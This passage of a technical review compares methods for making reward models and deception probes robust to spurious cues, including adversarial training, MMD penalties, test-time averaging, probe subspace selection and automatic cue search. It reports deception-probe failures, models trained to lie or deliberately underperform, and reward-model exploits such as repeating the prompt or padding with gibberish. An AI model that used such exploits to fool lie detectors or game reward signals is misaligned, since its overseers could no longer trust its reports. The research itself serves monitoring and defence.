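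The repaired probe also has some low scores that don't show in its averages. In every model, its lowest score was for a fictional persona. On Gemma 3, the shared-persona score for a wizard from the world of *Harry Potter* was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. On the same model, the earlier probe trained on replies in the same context averaged 0.934, compared with 0.900 for the repaired probe.

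The clearest sign of an undiscovered cue comes from the Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4. It scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each persona answer stayed with its original prompt, but only 0.171 under a shared persona. None of the three known cues explains this drop, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other cues probably remain.

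The follow-up question itself may cause the problem, though they did not test this. The persona's prompt is still in force when the model has to say whether it lied, and a committed conspiracy theorist would regard the true answer about the Moon landing as the lie. Nora's prompt may not have this effect, because it describes a belief and leaves the model free to disagree. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the three tests would have approved this probe.

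An AUROC of 0.171 means that the probe has found something related to the truth, since reversing its scores would give 0.829. But the same reversal would ruin its results on the other tests, and a developer monitoring a real model would not know when to apply it.

Von Klinski and colleagues never order their personas to lie, but a system prompt assigns the role, so they did not test lying without any instruction. Each conversation also lasts only a single turn. None of these studies tested the repaired probe on Luikham's tempted models or on the models trained to lie in Cooney and colleagues' study, where the instruction-pair probe did so badly. The repaired probe's results are all AUROCs, so they don't show how many lies it would catch at a low false-alarm rate.

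## Adversarial search, causal penalties and other rival methods

Training on edited pairs can leave a model relying on cues that nobody has identified. Other methods search for a model's failures, penalize its dependence on a cue, or correct its predictions after training. Some of them work without a list of cues, but few researchers have compared them directly with CDA.

### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

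In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly, then add them to the reward model's training data as rejected answers.

The difficulty is telling that an answer is bad without asking a person. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model as a rough check. Let R₁ be the reward model under attack and R₂ the second one, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T(x) be the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to prompt x. If an answer y scores above T(x), the generator earns

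R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

and otherwise it earns less than any such answer would. The researchers set λ to 8, 10 or 12, so the generator gains most from answers that R₂ strongly dislikes. Suppose λ is 10 and T(x) is 0. An answer that both models score at 1 earns −9, while an answer that R₁ scores at 0.5 and R₂ at −2 earns 20.5.

A filter keeps the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. Each one becomes the rejected answer in a pair, with an ordinary answer that has an above-average score as the preferred one. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

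The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models without anyone suggesting what to look for. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model rewarded answers without punctuation. Human judges checked a sample of 50 attacks per model and confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of them, respectively. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so a list of cues from one reward model might be of little use for another.

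However, Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search misses bad answers that both reward models score highly. This is a serious limitation for spurious features, because two models trained on similar preferences tend to learn the same ones. If both score long answers highly, R₂ gives a padded answer a high score, so the generator learns to avoid it. The method is therefore better suited to finding flaws peculiar to one model than biases in shared training data, which are the usual target of CDA.

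### What the search achieves and costs

Bukharin and colleagues tested the repaired reward models by training chatbots on them. In a controlled experiment, they used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The best chatbot was only slightly better than the best one trained with an ordinary reward model, but quality declined much less when training continued. The chatbots also showed little tendency to exploit length, so the gap described above caused no obvious problem here. With real preference data, chatbots stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many training steps.

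The average RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed most of the benefit, which supports the earlier argument for testing reward models by using them to train chatbots.

The closest comparison with CDA is against RRM, which borrows answers from other prompts. Bukharin and colleagues call RRM a strong baseline but found training much more stable with their own method. They point out that developers can use both.

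Two rounds of adversarial training, including training the final chatbot, took 672 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 224 for the ordinary procedure. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final chatbot worse, possibly because the pairs are too alike.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for a reward model's failures without using a second reward model. A chatbot trained to give good answers proposes likely next words, and the search favours those that lower the reward, which should produce a good answer with an undeservedly low score. In the same way, a chatbot trained on reversed preferences supplies bad answers with high scores. The researchers apply this search to 5% of the training pairs and retrain the reward model on the failures they find.

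Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test answers by padding them and by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy than an ordinary model or one trained with RRM. They also asked a language model to vary named attributes of an answer. This method found bad answers that the reward model overrated, but largely failed to find good ones that the reward model underrated.

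Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a reward model on edits to a named cue, but neither of these studies did. Their comparisons therefore favour adversarial search over one kind of augmentation, but don't show how adversarial search compares with deliberate edits.

### Penalising dependence on a named cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the training objective instead of adding examples to the data. They argue that counterfactual answers are too hard to write, for example when a response of length 100 has to be cut to length 50. Their method only requires measuring the cue in each existing answer.

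The penalty uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two groups of answers, such as short and long ones, let P and Q be the distributions of their rewards. Then

MMD(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)².

Here f ranges over a set of smooth functions of limited size. One function might measure the difference in average reward between the two groups, and another the difference in spread. MMD is the largest squared difference over all f in the set, and with the usual choice of functions it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

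For length, Wang and colleagues sort answers into 10, 20 or 30 bins and minimise

ordinary preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′),

where the sum covers all pairs of bins and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula applies the penalty to rewards, although the paper also describes applying it to the model's internal representation.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence from the cue does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Independence can also be the wrong goal. Suppose long answers are one point better on average because they contain more useful information. If a reward model measured quality perfectly, its scores would not be independent of length. To make them independent, the model would have to subtract a point from every long answer or ignore some of what makes long answers better. In the first case, it would penalize length itself, scoring a padded copy of a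 short answer one point below the original.

The ties used by Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem if the two answers really are equally good. Wang and colleagues avoid it by assumption, since their causal graph treats the parts of an answer that length does not affect as independent of length. They also try a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, so long answers can have higher rewards overall if they are preferred more often.

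### Results on sycophancy, length and discrimination

The table compares chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and with the two versions of the penalty. The review accuracies are averages over three topics, such as food or acting, that predicted a positive verdict in the training data. A lower discrimination number means age, race and gender influence the chatbot's decisions less.

| Test | Ordinary | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
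|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: prompts on which all 50 sampled answers contain "Yes, you are right." | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Discrimination, when the prompt states race and gender | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Discrimination, when a name implies them | 0.224 | 0.107 | 0.158 |
| Accuracy on Yelp reviews that mention the topic | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention the topic | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |

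The striking sycophancy result comes from a narrow test. Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. In their prompt template, the user always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce the chatbot's use of a stock phrase, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot stops agreeing with mistakes. Wang and colleagues also count a prompt as free of sycophancy if just one of the 50 answers omits the phrase.

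For length, the researchers trained 60 chatbots with the MMD penalty and 56 with ordinary reward models, most of them with a simple deduction for length. The MMD penalty gave a better trade-off between length and quality, with quality measured by wins against the original model. Reward models trained with stronger penalties ranked shorter answers higher. The experiment doesn't show whether they had started to score answers lower for being long, because it didn't compare answers with the same content but different lengths.

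The discrimination experiment used 35,567 conversations and 60 combinations of age, gender and race. Both versions reduced the overall effect of these attributes with little change in general quality. But the conditional version increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264 when only a name implied it. It also did badly on the film reviews, so neither version is a safe default.

Wang and colleagues argue that writing preference pairs to counter a bias is labour-intensive and often harms general performance. Their experiments did not include such pairs or any other form of CDA.

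Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid having to name the cue. Their model splits its representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A second predictor tries to recover people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training makes this as hard as possible. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. However, length also predicts preferences in the training data, so this training could push length into the causal part. The method also limits how much information the causal part can hold, but that limit alone doesn't distinguish useful predictors from spurious ones.

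### Averaging over edited copies at test time

The edits used in CDA can also correct a model after training. Matton and colleagues edit each new input to show every possible value of the cue, run the model on all the versions and average its predictions:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · M(τ(x, s)).

Here τ(x, s) is the input x with the cue set to s, M is the model's predicted probability of a positive label, and the weights wₛ add up to 1.

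Matton and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor has this form. Its weight for each cue value is how often that value accompanies the input's core content in the training data. The first worked example shows why. There, a core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and a cue agrees 90% of the time. Take an input whose core feature points to a positive label. The model predicts a positive label with a probability of 97% if the cue agrees and 31% if it doesn't. In the training data, the cue agrees with the core feature 74% of the time, so the best weights give

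0.74 × 97% + 0.26 × 31% = 80%,

which is exactly what the core feature alone implies. Equal weights give 64%, which is too cautious. But Matton and colleagues also prove that any fixed weights rank inputs in the same order as the best invariant predictor, so the AUROC is the same.

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The core content and the cue are independent among examples with the same label.
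- The model's predictions match the probabilities in its training data exactly.
- The editor changes only the cue and produces texts that could have occurred in the training data.
- Only the link between cue and label differs in the new setting.

The best weights are usually unknown. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model gives to each edited text. This requires those probabilities to be accurate too, and the edited versions to be equally natural apart from the cue. Their final method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled inputs and uses equal weights if any check fails.

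### Comparison with fine-tuning on balanced data

Matton and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model judges whether a mathematical solution is correct, and the cue is a user's stated opinion of it. In the other, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is gender. In the training data, for example, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men, and the test data reversed these shares. The table shows AUROC.

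| Task | Text the model learned to predict | No correction | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuning on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| | Input and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| | Input and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |

This is close to a direct comparison with CDA. The data included few male paralegals, so Matton and colleagues had to add biographies with the gender edited. For mathematics, they attached each opinion equally often to correct and incorrect solutions, much like counterfactual data substitution.

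Averaging did about as well as balanced training on occupations, but the results on mathematics were mixed. With training on the label only, averaging reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for balanced training. One likely reason is that training does little to teach a model to check mathematics when it can get most labels right from the user's opinion. Averaging removes the influence of the opinion but doesn't teach the model that skill, whereas balanced training makes it learn from the solutions themselves.

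When the models also learned to predict the input, averaging did slightly better on mathematics. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights then provide a second clue to the label, because the model assigns a higher probability to an edited text when the opinion fits the solution.

Both methods lose accuracy when the cue remains reliable. With training on input and label, and with opinions that followed the training pattern, AUROC on mathematics was 0.961 for the uncorrected models, 0.725 for Select-CTTA and 0.707 for balanced training.

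Averaging also works on models without task-specific fine-tuning. On mathematics with misleading opinions, it raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609. It requires no labelled data or retraining, but it does require editing each input and making one prediction per cue value. Replacing an opinion is trivial, but Claude Opus had to rewrite the biographies and Claude Sonnet had to check them.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a model at inference time. The correction improved accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter or had fewer exclamation marks, without lowering overall accuracy.

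### Choosing which activations a probe can use

Instead of changing a deception probe's training examples, researchers can restrict which parts of the activations it reads. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, use principal component analysis to find the 100 directions in which activations vary most, then look for a subset of them on which a probe transfers to new kinds of deception.

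They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on a role-playing dataset and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one in which a model deliberately performs badly. The table omits one of the insider-trading datasets because the ordinary probe already did well on it.

| Probe | AUROC: insider-trading report | AUROC: deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
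| Directions chosen using labelled test-type data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained directly on the new type of data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that a probe trained only on role-playing could transfer well if someone knew which directions to use. There, a search chose about 15 directions one at a time, according to how much each helped on labelled examples of the new type of deception. A developer facing an unknown type would not have those labels.

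The second row is more realistic. A language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each direction, described the difference and rated how well it would generalize. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 directions that received the top score in two separate runs. The 19 directions with the most variation did much worse on both tests. The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily did not transfer well either, which suggests that the probe relied on features specific to role-playing.

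This method does not need a named cue or an editor, but it depends on the language model's judgement of what will generalize. The improvement on deliberate underperformance was small, and all the results come from one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not compare the method with contrast pairs or test it together with the repaired lie-detection probe's training data, although a developer could change both the examples and the directions.

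### Searching for cues and checking them with edits

Methods that target a named cue require a way to find it. *UNMASK* automates the search for text classifiers. GPT-4o reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short computer program. One program checks whether more than half of the words in the shorter of two sentences also appear in the other. The programs run on the whole dataset, so nobody has to judge each example by hand.

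For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after faulty and duplicate programs were removed. The developers then used a statistical test on one part of the data to find patterns that predict a label, repeated the test on another part, and kept the best ten.

A pattern can predict the label in the data without influencing a particular model. To test whether a model uses a pattern, GPT-4o edits examples to remove it while preserving the label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label. The model counts as using the pattern if removing it reliably lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing word-overlap patterns had the largest effects on BERT, lowering the probability by 11 to 15 points.

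The pattern most strongly correlated with a label, which combines words such as "always" in the premise with words such as "never" in the hypothesis, failed the check for both models. *UNMASK* treats this as evidence that a strong correlation need not influence a model. But the test had only 27 distinct examples, and removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, so the sample may have been too small.

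The search also worked on a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns it found contained identity terms. These terms covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups, all except "male" and "female".

The developers used the programs to sort the training data into groups, then tried several existing methods for reducing reliance on the cues. On HANS, a test of reliance on word overlap, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. On the comments, retraining only the model's last layer on balanced groups worked best, raising accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used human group labels. The best method on HANS was among the weaker ones on the comments.

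*UNMASK* deliberately keeps its edited examples out of training, citing Joshi and He's finding that the benefit of training on such examples depends on the type of edit. It therefore does not directly compare its method with CDA, although the patterns it verified would be natural targets for label-preserving edits.

They also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a collection of preference comparisons, without checking any reward model. They found links between preferences and length, formatting and apologetic refusals. The link with refusals shows the limits of a purely statistical search, because refusing may be the correct response to a harmful request, so the pattern can be part of the core feature.

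One full run on MNLI cost about $9.54, mostly for edits. The search can find only cues that a short program can express, which excludes many differences in topic or style. When several patterns occur in one example, the editor removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate each one's influence.

### How the methods compare

The table separates mathematical guarantees from experimental results. A method without a guarantee may still work well in practice.

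| Method | Must someone name the cue? | Is an editor necessary? | Guarantee and assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA that keeps the label | Yes | Yes, before training | The cue stops predicting the label, if the edits balance it exactly and change nothing else | An edited copy of each example |
| CDA that changes the label | No | Yes, before training | Unedited properties stop predicting the label, if the edits isolate the core feature; unedited core features also lose their influence | Careful edits, at $0.65 each in the 2019 study |
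| Adversarial training (Bukharin and colleagues) | No | No, but it needs a generator and a second reward model | None; the search misses errors that both reward models share | About three times the usual computing |
| MMD penalty (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | No, but someone must measure the cue in every answer | Rewards are independent of the cue in the training data, if the penalty reaches zero; this does not ensure invariance for each answer | Tuning the penalty, and a possible loss of accuracy |
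| Averaging over edits (Matton and colleagues) | Yes, with all its values | Yes, for every new input | The best invariant predictor, if the model, editor and weights are exact and only the link between cue and label changes; fixed weights preserve its ranking | One edit and one prediction per cue value |
| Choosing directions for a probe (Yoo and Skapars) | No | No | None | Language-model descriptions and ratings of 100 directions |
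| Automatic search (*UNMASK*) | No, but a short program must be able to express it | Yes, to check whether the model uses the cue | None that it finds every cue; the check assumes that edits remove only the intended pattern | About $9.54 per run, plus a separate repair |
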